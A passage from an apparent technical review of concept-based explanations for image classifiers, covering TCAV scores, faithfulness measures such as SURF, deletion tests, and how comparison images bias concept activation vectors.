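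Many different changes to an activation would add one unit of a concept. The formula uses the smallest one, which leaves alone whatever the concept doesn't depend on. It can also score several concepts at once, but the scores may then look strange. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the output is $x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts are $x_0$ and $x_0 + 0.1x_1$. The concepts get about 1 and 1.1 when scored separately but −9 and 10 when scored together, because raising the first by 1 while holding the second fixed requires $x_1$ to fall by 10.

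On real datasets, concept gradients placed more of the labelled concepts among the thirty highest scores than CAVs did. The advantage was 6 per cent when each method used its best layer and 30 per cent on average across layers. These labels record what people see in the images, so the result is only indirect evidence about what the network uses.

### Which score suits which question

The choice of score should depend on the question, and values from different scores aren't comparable. ConceptSHAP and TCAR don't quite fit any of the three questions, so the table gives the question each is used to answer.

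| Score | Quantity | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Share of images with a positive slope | Would slightly more of the concept usually raise the logit? |
| Average sensitivity | Mean slope | How fast would the logit rise on average? |
| Concept gradient | Slope per unit of a concept that may be curved | How fast would the logit of this image rise? |
| RCAV | Change in probability after a larger step | Would much more of the concept raise the class's probability? |
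| Visual-TCAV | Part of the logit, positive evidence only | How much did the concept contribute here? |
| Sobol index | Share of the output's variance | Can one rule out that the concept matters at this layer? |
| Causal concept effect | Change in output after editing the image | Does the prediction need the concept? |
| ConceptSHAP | Share of recovered accuracy | How much does the concept add to a sufficient set? |
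| TCAR | Share of images inside the concept's region | Does the layer encode the concept in most images of the class? |

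## Do the explanations match what the classifier computes?

A score can measure something sensible and still misdescribe the classifier. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the classifier computes. Measuring it directly requires a surrogate, a simple rule that calculates the classifier's output from the concepts and their scores. Suppose an explanation of a zebra photograph gives "stripes" a strength of 2 and an importance of 3, and "grass" a strength of 1 and an importance of 1. A surrogate that multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds the results would predict a logit of 7. If the classifier's logit is 7.1, the explanation accounts for almost all of it, but if the logit is 15, a concept is missing or has the wrong importance.

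*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines a surrogate's error as the average squared difference between its probability and the classifier's, over a stated distribution of inputs. The distribution matters because an explanation that works for street scenes by day may fail at night. Since the surrogate is compared with the classifier rather than with the correct label, a faithful surrogate must also output "dalmatian" when the classifier mistakes an ox for a dalmatian.

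ProtoPNet classifies images using its prototype scores, so it needs no separate surrogate. Methods that explain an already trained network need one, but many of their designers have used deletion tests instead.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the concepts ranked most important one by one and records how fast the classifier's score or accuracy falls. A steep fall counts as evidence that the explanation picked the right concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the reverse for heatmaps, an insertion test that starts from a blank image and adds the most important parts back.

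The methods differ in how they remove a concept. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD replaces them with plausible image content, and HU-MCD masks the region inside the network. CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero and rebuilds the activation.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections to all of these. One is that nobody knows how to remove a whole concept while leaving every other concept alone. Replacing it with grey pixels or zeros doesn't guarantee this. For example, a grey disc where a wheel used to be still has the shape of a wheel. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) cites the ROAD study, which showed that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class.

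The other objection is that the altered input may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The classifier's output can then drop because the image is unusual, regardless of how important the concept is. Methods that use unrealistic inputs can also be deliberately deceived. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features from these methods by changing its behaviour only on such inputs.

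Researchers have tried to fix these tests. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images so that their unfamiliarity no longer explains the drop in accuracy, but it then tests the retrained model instead of the original. *FunnyBirds* (2023) avoids the problem by using computer-generated birds of 50 invented species. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail, and the image still resembles others in the dataset. This addresses both objections well, but only for networks trained on these birds.

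Deletion tests sometimes separate methods that get the same insertion score. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compared four methods on photographs of the retina. All four scored 0.98 for insertion, but their deletion scores ranged from 0.455 for ICE to 0.954 for the paper's own method (higher is better), with CRAFT at 0.850. *FACE* (2025) also found that CRAFT scored higher than ICE for deletion, at 0.752 against 0.484, using a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. By the deletion test, CRAFT is more faithful than ICE.

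A drop after deletion is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) deleted named concepts from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Removing the most influential concept changed 6 per cent of predictions, and removing the top ten changed 17 per cent. The paper takes this steady rise as confirmation that the concepts play a causal role. But removing more concepts of almost any kind tends to change more predictions, so the results should be compared with those from deleting the same number of concepts at random, a control that the video study does include.

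### A linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja compare the surrogate's output directly with the classifier's instead of deleting concepts. The ICE and ConceptSHAP papers did this too, but Kumar and Ahuja think their surrogates make the explanations look more faithful than they are. Both surrogates rebuild the activation before classifying it, and ConceptSHAP's uses an extra trained network to do so. Neither uses the importance scores, so wrong scores can't lower the measured faithfulness. Both papers also measure the error for only one class per image.

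Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), is based on what a network's final layer does. For class $i$, that layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a list of weights $f_i$ and adds up the products. One can rewrite this as a direction and a length:

$$y_i = h \cdot f_i = \Big(h \cdot \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert}\Big)\,\lVert f_i\rVert.$$

With weights (3, 4) and an activation of (2, 1), the logit is 6 + 4 = 10. The weight vector has direction (0.6, 0.8) and length 5. The activation's projection onto that direction is 2, and multiplying it by the length gives 10 again. The final layer therefore has the form of an explanation with one concept per class, where each concept's importance is the length of that class's weight vector.

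SURF puts the explanation's own concepts into the same form:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, s_{i,k}.$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ measures how strongly concept $k$ of class $i$ appears in the image, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's importance. The formula requires no training. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate represents the calculation a reader must do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction, so a complicated surrogate only hides how hard that calculation is.

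They then measure two errors over $N$ images and $C$ classes:

$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\lvert y_i-\hat{y}_i\rvert, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\lvert p_i-\hat{p}_i\rvert,$$

where $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ are the probabilities that softmax produces from the two sets of logits. If the network's probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability error is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4. It always lies between 0 and 1, so one can compare networks. The logit error has no fixed scale, but it reveals mistakes about unlikely classes, which softmax makes almost invisible.

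### Checking the measure

No one knows how faithful an ordinary explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness is known. The perfect one has the same directions and lengths as the network's final layer. The partly random one has the same directions, but its importances are random numbers between 0 and 1. The fully random one has random directions as well. A sound measure should give zero error for the perfect explanation and a larger error for each more random one. The table shows the probability errors, averaged over ten runs.

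| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF ranks the explanations in the right order. ICE's measure can't detect random importances because it doesn't use importances. ConceptSHAP's measure rates the fully random explanation as by far the best. Its extra network, which has about a million parameters, picks the same top class as the classifier for 97.6 per cent of images.

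SURF had an advantage here because the perfect explanation has exactly the form SURF assumes. Kumar and Ahuja also left deletion tests out of the comparison, so their case against those tests rests on argument and on earlier work with heatmaps.

### The benchmark

For the main test, Kumar and Ahuja fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. They then applied seven methods that find concepts automatically, six of which have appeared above. The seventh, CDISCO, finds directions with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, and scores them with gradients. Each method could use five concepts per class, except the sparse autoencoder, which learned 505 directions shared by all classes and used five at a time.

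The last row of the table comes from the sanity check, which used the same network.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6 | 0.068 |
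| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Fully random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3 | 0.00 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Compared with random directions given random importances, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have almost the same probability error, and four of the seven methods have a larger logit error.

Yet CRAFT's surrogate picks the same top class as the network for 90.6 per cent of images. Suppose the network gives one class a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other 100. A surrogate that gives that class only 0.02 and each of the others 0.0098 still ranks it first, with a probability error of 0.88. Such an explanation identifies the top class but gives almost no information about how far ahead it is. The rank correlation between CRAFT's surrogate and the network, which compares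 the order of all 101 classes and would be 1 for identical orders, is close to zero.

The ranking also conflicts with the deletion tests, in which CRAFT easily beat ICE. The networks and images were different, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but someone choosing between the two methods would pick ICE based on the ranking and CRAFT based on the deletion tests.

Results on other tasks varied widely by method. MCD reproduced a network's yes-or-no answers about facial attributes with 96.6 per cent accuracy, while CRAFT's accuracy was 19.6 per cent, far worse than guessing. For a vision transformer that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. The appendix to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* repeats the object test on two other networks. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest error on both, but its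 error on VGG11 was still 0.567.

Only MCD and HU-MCD became steadily more faithful as the number of concepts grew. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when there were few concepts, although it had done better in a deletion test in its designers' own paper.

### Why the errors are so large

Kumar and Ahuja offer two explanations. Most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, but SURF requires a score for every class on every image. The "zebra" concepts must therefore produce a sensible (presumably low) zebra logit for a photograph of a cab, even though they were never fitted to such images. ConceptSHAP and the sparse autoencoder avoid this problem because their concepts are shared across classes. MCD and HU-MCD do have this problem, but each of their concepts spans several directions and so covers more of the activation.

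The other reason is that most methods don't require the concepts' contributions to add up to the logit. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD guarantee an exact sum, but only by including a remainder that nobody can interpret. Kumar and Ahuja set MCD's remainder to zero because users never see it, which makes the sum inexact.

A third likely cause is that SURF uses each importance as a multiplier, although some importance scores were not designed for that. CRAFT's Sobol index is a share of variance and has no sign. The appendix states that ICE's importances came from TCAV, whose usual score is a share of images, although ICE's own calculation at this layer gives exact contributions. In the sanity check, correct directions with random importances produced a probability error of 0.862 and the same top class for 97.5 per cent of images, much like CRAFT's result. Unsuitable multipliers alone could therefore account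 for much of the error. In Kumar and Ahuja's defence, a user who sees a list of concepts with importances has no better rule for combining them.

Some researchers avoid the problem by building a new classifier. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, designed a network that lets users trace each concept's contribution to the logit from any layer. This approach doesn't help explain existing networks.

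SURF covers only the final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. The final layer should be the easy case, because Fel and colleagues found in deletion and insertion tests that importance scores become more faithful towards the end of a network. Kumar and Ahuja also didn't test TCAV with concepts chosen by a person, and the errors they report don't measure whether people understand the concepts.

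### Tests with hand-picked concepts

Researchers test TCAV by training classifiers that have to rely on a known concept and checking whether TCAV identifies it. A surrogate would be a poor test because TCAV is not designed to reproduce the logit.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) did this with FunnyBirds in *Navigating Neural Space*. They generated ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular wing, and chose all the other parts at random. The defining part was the only valid clue, so its TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. When the CAVs came from linear classifiers, as they usually do, the scores understated the dependence on that part in two of three networks. CAVs computed by subtracting average activations gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three. The researchers attribute the understated scores to the linear classifier, which picks the direction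 that best separates the two sets of images, even if that direction tilts away from the concept to cancel out unrelated variation.

Their measure ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 counts as a full success. It also can't distinguish a good CAV from a bad one at layers where TCAV scores can only be 0 or 1. In the skin-image study by Rahman and colleagues, 95.8 per cent of the scores from Captum's version of TCAV were 0 or 1. That version found the target in none of the three matched classifiers they tried it on.

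Rahman and colleagues compared TCAV with an audit that uses a generative model to add a skin sign to an image and records the change in the classifier's logit. The audit identified the correct sign for all 16 classifiers that were each trained to detect one sign, including the vision transformers on which TCAV had failed. Its concept rankings were also more stable. When the researchers retrained a classifier of the same design, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.88 for the audit and 0.32 for TCAV. However, increasing pigmentation also made the images look as if they had more of a different sign, a blue-white veil.

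Such a test can mislead, as the researchers' first attempt did. They trained a classifier to detect the veil, but the images with high and low veil labels differed much more in visible blood vessels. The audit found a strong response to blood vessels and so failed the test, while TCAV passed because its concept images came from the same flawed labels. The researchers therefore switched to matched pairs of images. Even with matched pairs, a classifier trained to detect one sign may use something else that accompanies it.

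An easier check relies on known patterns in the training data. *E-TCAV* uses a collection of celebrity photographs in which 99.35 per cent of the blond people wear no necktie, so "necktie" should get a low score for "blond". The check is only approximate, because a network may not have learned the pattern.

A CAV can also affect the logit as reported but be labelled with the wrong concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise 148 kinds of object from a ResNet50's activations. For each object, they then trained a second classifier, using as positive examples 50 images that the first had wrongly accepted. The positive examples for the second "car" classifier, for instance, contained no cars. On average, the second classifiers still recognised the real objects with 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the originals,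 and their CAVs pointed in similar directions to the original ones (average cosine similarity 0.62). The "car" CAV responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars.

The names still had some meaning, though. A small step along the "dog" CAV raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most other classes. At several late layers, this difference disappeared.

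Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar problem in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which measure an image's activation along a set of CAVs and predict the class from those values alone. For each bird photograph, they checked what share of the most important concepts had been marked as present by annotators, and whether each concept's heatmap fell on the right part of the bird. In many cases, the top concepts weren't in the picture. When they were, the heatmap often covered the whole bird or the wrong part. Such an explanation shows exactly how the model gets its prediction from the concept values, but a reader who took the concept names literally would be misled.

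## How do the comparison images change a concept's direction and score?

Users usually take a CAV's comparison images at random from a large collection of photographs and treat them as neutral. Different samples from the same collection give slightly different CAVs. Larger samples reduce this random variation but not bias. If the whole collection differs from the concept images in something besides the concept, every sample pushes the CAV in the same wrong direction.

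### How fast the variation shrinks

Wenkmann and Garreau analysed the random variation in the situation most users face. The user has a fixed set of $n$ concept images, because collecting them takes work. In Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concepts, a concept has about 50 examples on average. Random photographs are easy to get, so the user can take any number $N$ of them. The variance of a CAV is then the sum of the variances of its entries when the user repeats the calculation with the same concept images and new random photographs.

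If the user fits the CAV by subtracting the average activation of the comparison images from that of the concept images, the variance is exactly

$$\text{Var}(v_N) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_R)}{N},$$

where $\text{tr}(\Sigma_R)$ is the total variance of a single comparison image's activation. If that total is 50, then 100 images give a variance of 0.5 and 1,000 images give 0.05.

Logistic regression, which fits the probability that an image belongs to the concept set, has no such simple formula. For this case Wenkmann and Garreau proved that

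$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

The difference between the CAV and its limit $v_\infty$, multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, approaches a normal distribution whose spread doesn't depend on $N$. The CAV's variance therefore again falls roughly as $1/N$. The proof assumes that the CAV converges, which the researchers checked in experiments but did not prove.

In their main image experiment, they varied $N$ from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value for the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a ResNet-50. They fitted curves to the variances. The table shows the factor by which the fitted variance falls when $N$ rises from 30 to 300. The $1/N$ rule predicts a factor of 10.

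| Way of fitting the CAV | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.3 | 10 |
| Logistic regression | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Support vector machine | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to separate the two sets with the widest margin. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that all the methods roughly follow the $1/N$ rule, but the SVM's variance barely falls. Their theorem for SVMs assumes that training finds the exact optimum. The usual software instead adjusts the boundary in small steps, using the images in random order, so some of the remaining variance may come from the training itself. The original TCAV software trains an SVM this way by default.

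The variance also depended on the layer and on how the researchers scaled the activations, so enough images for one network may be too few for another.

### Why the score can stay unstable

The variance of a concept sensitivity also falls as $1/N$, but in most of the experiments by Wenkmann and Garreau, the variance of the TCAV score eventually stopped falling as they added comparison images. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero.

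If an image's sensitivity would be exactly zero with infinitely many comparison images, then with any finite number it will be slightly above or below zero, with about equal chance. Adding images makes the error smaller but doesn't make its sign more predictable. Borderline images also tend to change sign together because they share the same CAV. If 30 out of 100 zebra images have clearly positive sensitivities, 30 have clearly negative ones, and the other 40 are borderline with similar gradients, the score may jump between 0.3 and 0.7 from one random set of comparison images to the next.

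Sensitivities of exactly zero are presumably rare, but very small ones cause nearly the same problem. Suppose an image has a true sensitivity of 0.01, and using $N$ comparison images adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. The estimated sensitivity then has the wrong sign 46 per cent of the time with 100 comparison images, and still 16 per cent of the time with 10,000.

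This matters much more in some cases than in others. For the three textures in the earlier ResNet-50 layer, with CAVs from logistic regression, the fitted curve levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion. For a network that predicts people's income from tabular data, with SVM-based CAVs for "female", it levels off at about 0.27, so one run could easily give 0.4 and the next 0.7.

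### One large set or many small ones

To reduce this variation, Kim and colleagues average the score over several runs. If $s$ independent runs each have variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/s$. In the zebra example, the score is 0.3 or 0.7, so its standard deviation is 0.2. Averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.04, and the average settles near the neutral value of 0.5.

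When a fixed number $R$ of comparison images is divided among $s$ runs, each run gets only $R/s$. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the averaged score kept falling as they divided 2,000 images into more subsets. They recommend many runs of modest size for a stable TCAV score, although doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long. If the goal is a stable CAV, for example to edit a network's activations, they recommend one large set and the difference of means.

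In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object to splitting the comparison images into smaller sets, because each smaller set gives a noisier CAV. The average score over many noisy runs is stable but too close to 0.5. For an image with a true sensitivity of 0.05 and the same error of $1/\sqrt{N}$ as before, a single set of 2,000 comparison images gives the right sign 99 per cent of the time, but a set of 50 does so only 64 per cent of the time. Over 40 runs of 50 comparison images each, the image therefore adds an average of about 0.64 to the count instead of nearly 1.

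Their alternative uses all the images for one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x)\big).$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If $\alpha$ is 10, a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.54 and one of −0.01 counts as 0.46. In TCAV, they would count as 1 and 0. A sensitivity of 0.5 still counts as almost exactly 1.

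Schnoor, Said and colleagues assume normally distributed errors and derive a value of $\alpha$ that lets a single CAV give the same average score as the multi-run method, with no more variance. Another value turns each term into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. The user has to choose $\alpha$ carefully, because a fixed $\alpha$ makes the score depend on the scale of the gradients, which does not affect the original count.

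### Stripes and grass

None of this helps against bias. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one measuring stripes and the other grass. The concept images show striped animals outdoors, and their average activation is (1, 0.8). The user fits the CAV as a difference of means and computes the sensitivity of an image whose gradient is (−0.2, 0.5).

| Comparison images | Average activation | CAV before scaling | Sensitivity |
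|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor photographs | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.7) | −0.18 + 0.35 = +0.17 |
| Outdoor photographs | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.9, 0) | −0.18 + 0 = −0.18 |

The gradient shows that stripes lower this logit and grass raises it. The outdoor photographs contain as much grass as the concept images, so the grass cancels out and the sensitivity is negative, as it should be. With the indoor photographs, the "striped" CAV also points towards grass, and the effect of the grass outweighs that of the stripes, so the sensitivity is positive. If every image in the class had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 1 with indoor photographs and 0 with outdoor ones, even though the network and the concept images are the same in both cases. Scaling the CAVs to length 1 would not change the signs.

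Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give formulas that separate the two kinds of error. They treat both sets of images as random samples. For a difference of means,

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_R, \qquad \text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_R}{n_R},$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the true average activations for the concept and comparison images, $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_R$ are their covariances, and $n_C$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of images. Those numbers appear only in the second formula. If the grass entry has a variance of 0.16 within each set, then 50 images per set give the CAV's grass entry a standard deviation of 0.08, and 5,000 per set reduce this to 0.008. The average grass entry stays at 0.7 in both cases.

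Logistic regression has the same dependence. A step in the proof by Wenkmann and Garreau implies that its limit is

$$v_\infty = \frac{n}{\lambda}\,(\bar{x}_C - \tilde{z}),$$

where $\bar{x}_C$ is the average activation of the $n$ concept images and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The term $\tilde{z}$ is a weighted average of the comparison activations, in which an activation counts exponentially more the further it lies in the direction of the CAV. The comparison images that most resemble the concept therefore have the most influence, and a different source of images gives a different limit.

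Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues call the choice of comparison images "rather arbitrary" and say earlier work largely overlooked how strongly a CAV can depend on it. Someone who wants a particular score can also choose these images to manipulate the result.

A random sample of comparison images reflects the collection it comes from, so it isn't necessarily neutral. For example, if the concept images are close-ups of striped textures, ordinary photographs lack stripes but also contain objects and backgrounds. Using other textures for comparison would remove this second difference.

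### Why the significance test doesn't detect bias

TCAV's significance test can't detect a flaw in the concept images or in the source of the comparison images, because both stay the same in every run.

In the grass example, 500 runs with indoor photographs would give sensitivities scattered around +0.17. Nearly all the TCAV scores would be close to 1, so "striped" would pass the test as a concept that raises the logit. With outdoor photographs instead, nearly all the scores would be close to 0, and "striped" would pass as a concept that lowers the logit. Adding more runs would make both results more statistically significant.

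Comparing the scores with those of random concepts, as Captum does, doesn't solve the problem. A random CAV separates one set of indoor photographs from another, so it doesn't consistently point towards grass. The "striped" CAV does, so it stands out from the random ones because of grass rather than stripes.

A user can look for bias by repeating the whole procedure with comparison images from a different source. If using outdoor photographs instead of indoor ones changes the conclusion about stripes, the score reflects something besides stripes. Getting the same conclusion from both is weaker evidence that the score reflects only stripes, because both sources may lack the same feature.

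### False alarms in skin images

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested CAVs on a signal that the network could not have learned. They trained a VGG-16 to classify skin conditions, then inserted a picture of a microscope lens into some of the test images. The training images contained no such lens, so its importance should have been close to zero.

The researchers made several test sets with increasingly strong correlations between the lens and melanoma, from 0.30 to 0.94. In these sets, images with a lens also included a higher share of melanomas than images without one. Importance scores based on CAVs stayed high in all of these sets.

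A second test measured the importance of a timestamp to a network that had learned to rely on the lens and had never seen a timestamp. This time the timestamp tended to appear on the test images with a lens. Scores based on SVMs gave it between 0.5 and 11 per cent of the total importance and varied widely between similar test sets. Scores based on differences of means gave it about 9 per cent. An equal share among the 18 concepts and classes would have been 5.6 per cent.

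These are clear false alarms, but correlation may not be the only cause. In the lens test, the CAV scores rose and fell as the correlation increased, instead of rising steadily.

Rane and colleagues propose ICON, a method that considers all the concepts together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains. When several concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the strongest of them. ICON gave the lens and the timestamp less than 1 per cent each in the network's last two layers. On simulated images with known answers, it was more accurate than seven other methods at the inner layers, but its error at one of those layers was still 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for the next-best method.

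ICON needs labels for every concept it should account for. It also measures how much the activations vary with a concept, not how much the concept affects the logit.

### Separating two sets is different from finding the concept

The method used to fit the CAV also affects its direction. SVMs and logistic regression find the direction that best separates the two sets of images. Pahde and colleagues blamed this for the understated scores in their FunnyBirds experiment.

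Suppose stripes raise the first number in an activation by 1 and leave the second unchanged. Brighter lighting raises both numbers by the same amount, and lighting varies at random in both sets of images. A classifier that uses only the first number will misclassify some bright, plain images as striped. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the lighting, so the best weights are close to (1, −1), although the concept's direction is still (1, 0). If the logit is the sum of the two numbers, adding stripes raises it, but its sensitivity along (1, −1) is zero.

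Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, shows where the difference comes from. Its direction is

$$v \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C - \mu_R),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each group. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of noisy numbers and uses correlations to cancel noise. A difference of means leaves this factor out. The two directions are the same if the activations vary equally in all directions around each group's average. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, use this connection to explain when an SVM and a difference of means agree, since an SVM amounts to Fisher's method applied only to the points that determine its boundary.

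Pahde and colleagues analysed an example like the one with lighting, but added a little independent noise to both numbers. With a lighting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the best separating direction is about (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees away from the concept. They also found that a change of units can turn the direction from logistic regression away from the concept. If one number in every activation becomes 1,000 times larger, the matching entry in the difference of means also becomes 1,000 times larger, but in logistic regression without a penalty it becomes 1,000 times smaller.

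Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label $t$ from the activation, it predicts each number $a_i$ in the activation from the label:

$$v_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(a_i, t)}{\text{Var}(t)}.$$

When the label is simply yes or no, this is exactly the difference of means.

Pahde and colleagues measured a concept's true direction by making pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as the same skin photograph with and without a timestamp, and subtracting one image's activation from the other's. They did this for all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 on three datasets. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction in every case, but the linear classifiers separated the images better.

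In the FunnyBirds experiment, most of the classifiers recognised the concept in new images more than 90 per cent of the time. Nearly all the TCAV scores, including those that were too low, also passed a significance test with 500 CAVs. A concept's direction can therefore be poor even when its classifier is accurate and its score is significant.

The direction also mattered when the researchers retrained a VGG-16 to ignore timestamps, which it had learned to associate with melanoma. Before retraining, it classified 28 per cent of timestamped images correctly. Retraining with an SVM-based CAV raised this to 36 per cent, and with a pattern-based CAV to 69 per cent. The gap was much smaller for real sticking plasters, at 78 against 79 per cent. Pahde and colleagues still consider linear classifiers better for detecting whether an image contains a concept.

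### FastCAV

Schmalwasser and colleagues arrived at almost the same method while looking for a faster one. FastCAV subtracts the average activation of all the images from the average of the concept images:

$$v \propto \bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_{\text{all}}.$$

The overall average lies on the line between the averages of the concept and comparison sets, so FastCAV points in the same direction as the difference of means. FastCAV, the difference of means and the pattern-based CAV for yes-or-no labels are the same vector when scaled to length 1.

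The researchers compared FastCAV with SVMs using 60 concept images and 30 sets of 60 random photographs. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average. The table shows how accurately each method separated the concept images from the random photographs, and the average cosine similarity of the resulting CAVs.

| Network | Accuracy (FastCAV / SVM) | Similarity across random sets (FastCAV / SVM) | Similarity between the two methods |
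|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.40 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.82 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.84 |

SVM-based CAVs and FastCAVs separate the images about equally well, but FastCAVs are more stable. On Inception-v3, changing the random photographs typically turned an SVM-based CAV by about 70 degrees and a FastCAV by about 37. Schmalwasser and colleagues partly attribute the difference to randomness in SVM training.

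The choice of method affected the conclusions less. For the ladybird class in GoogLeNet, polka dots and stripes scored higher than zigzags with both methods, and FastCAV's scores usually varied less. The researchers suspect that stripes scored well because many ladybird photographs show blades of grass.

A more stable CAV can still be biased. In the earlier example, lighting did not affect pattern-based CAVs because it varied in the same way in both sets of images. But grass is more common in the striped images than in the indoor photographs, so a difference of means includes the full difference in grass.

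A linear classifier may do better or worse, because it gives more weight to differences that are more consistent. Suppose the stripes entry has a variance of 0.01 within each set, the grass entry has a variance of 0.16, and the two are uncorrelated. Fisher's method divides each difference in means by the variance, which gives weights of 0.9/0.01 = 90 for stripes and 0.7/0.16 = 4.4 for grass, and the sensitivity has the right sign even with indoor photographs. If the two variances are swapped, the weights are 5.6 and 70, and the "striped" CAV mostly represents grass.

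### Controlling for other concepts

The simplest remedy is to choose comparison images that differ from the concept images only in lacking the concept, as Storås and Sundgaard tried to do for retinal signs. Elisha and colleagues instead compare image regions showing one concept with regions showing the other concepts they found for the class. As in relative TCAV, the resulting CAV might represent "wheel rather than road or building".

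If the images have labels for several concepts, a user can adjust for them statistically. *ConceptBasis* (2026) gives the example of a CAV for "airplane" that also captures sky. It corrects this by fitting the effects of all the labelled concepts on the activations together. For stripes and grass, this means comparing striped and unstriped images that have the same amount of grass, which would give (0.9, 0). The method needs some striped images without grass or some grassy images without stripes, because regression can't separate their effects if the two always occur together.

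Another approach adjusts the CAVs afterwards. In a collection of celebrity photographs, the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions because both are common in pictures of men. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that the TCAV score for either concept therefore includes some of the other's effect. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) trains the CAVs to be closer to perpendicular while still pointing towards their own concepts. This would work well for stripes and grass, which the example places on separate axes. But a network may represent two related concepts in overlapping directions, and forcing those apart could make both CAVs less accurate. The adjustment also can't remove grass from the "striped" CAV unless someone has included grass as a concept.

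## How do the concept images and the probe dataset bias the result?

A CAV is built from comparison images and concept images. The concept images often come from whichever collection has suitable labels. A probe dataset is the collection of images from which an explanation method learns its concepts. The most common is Broden, which combines four smaller datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts.

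### One classifier, two probe datasets

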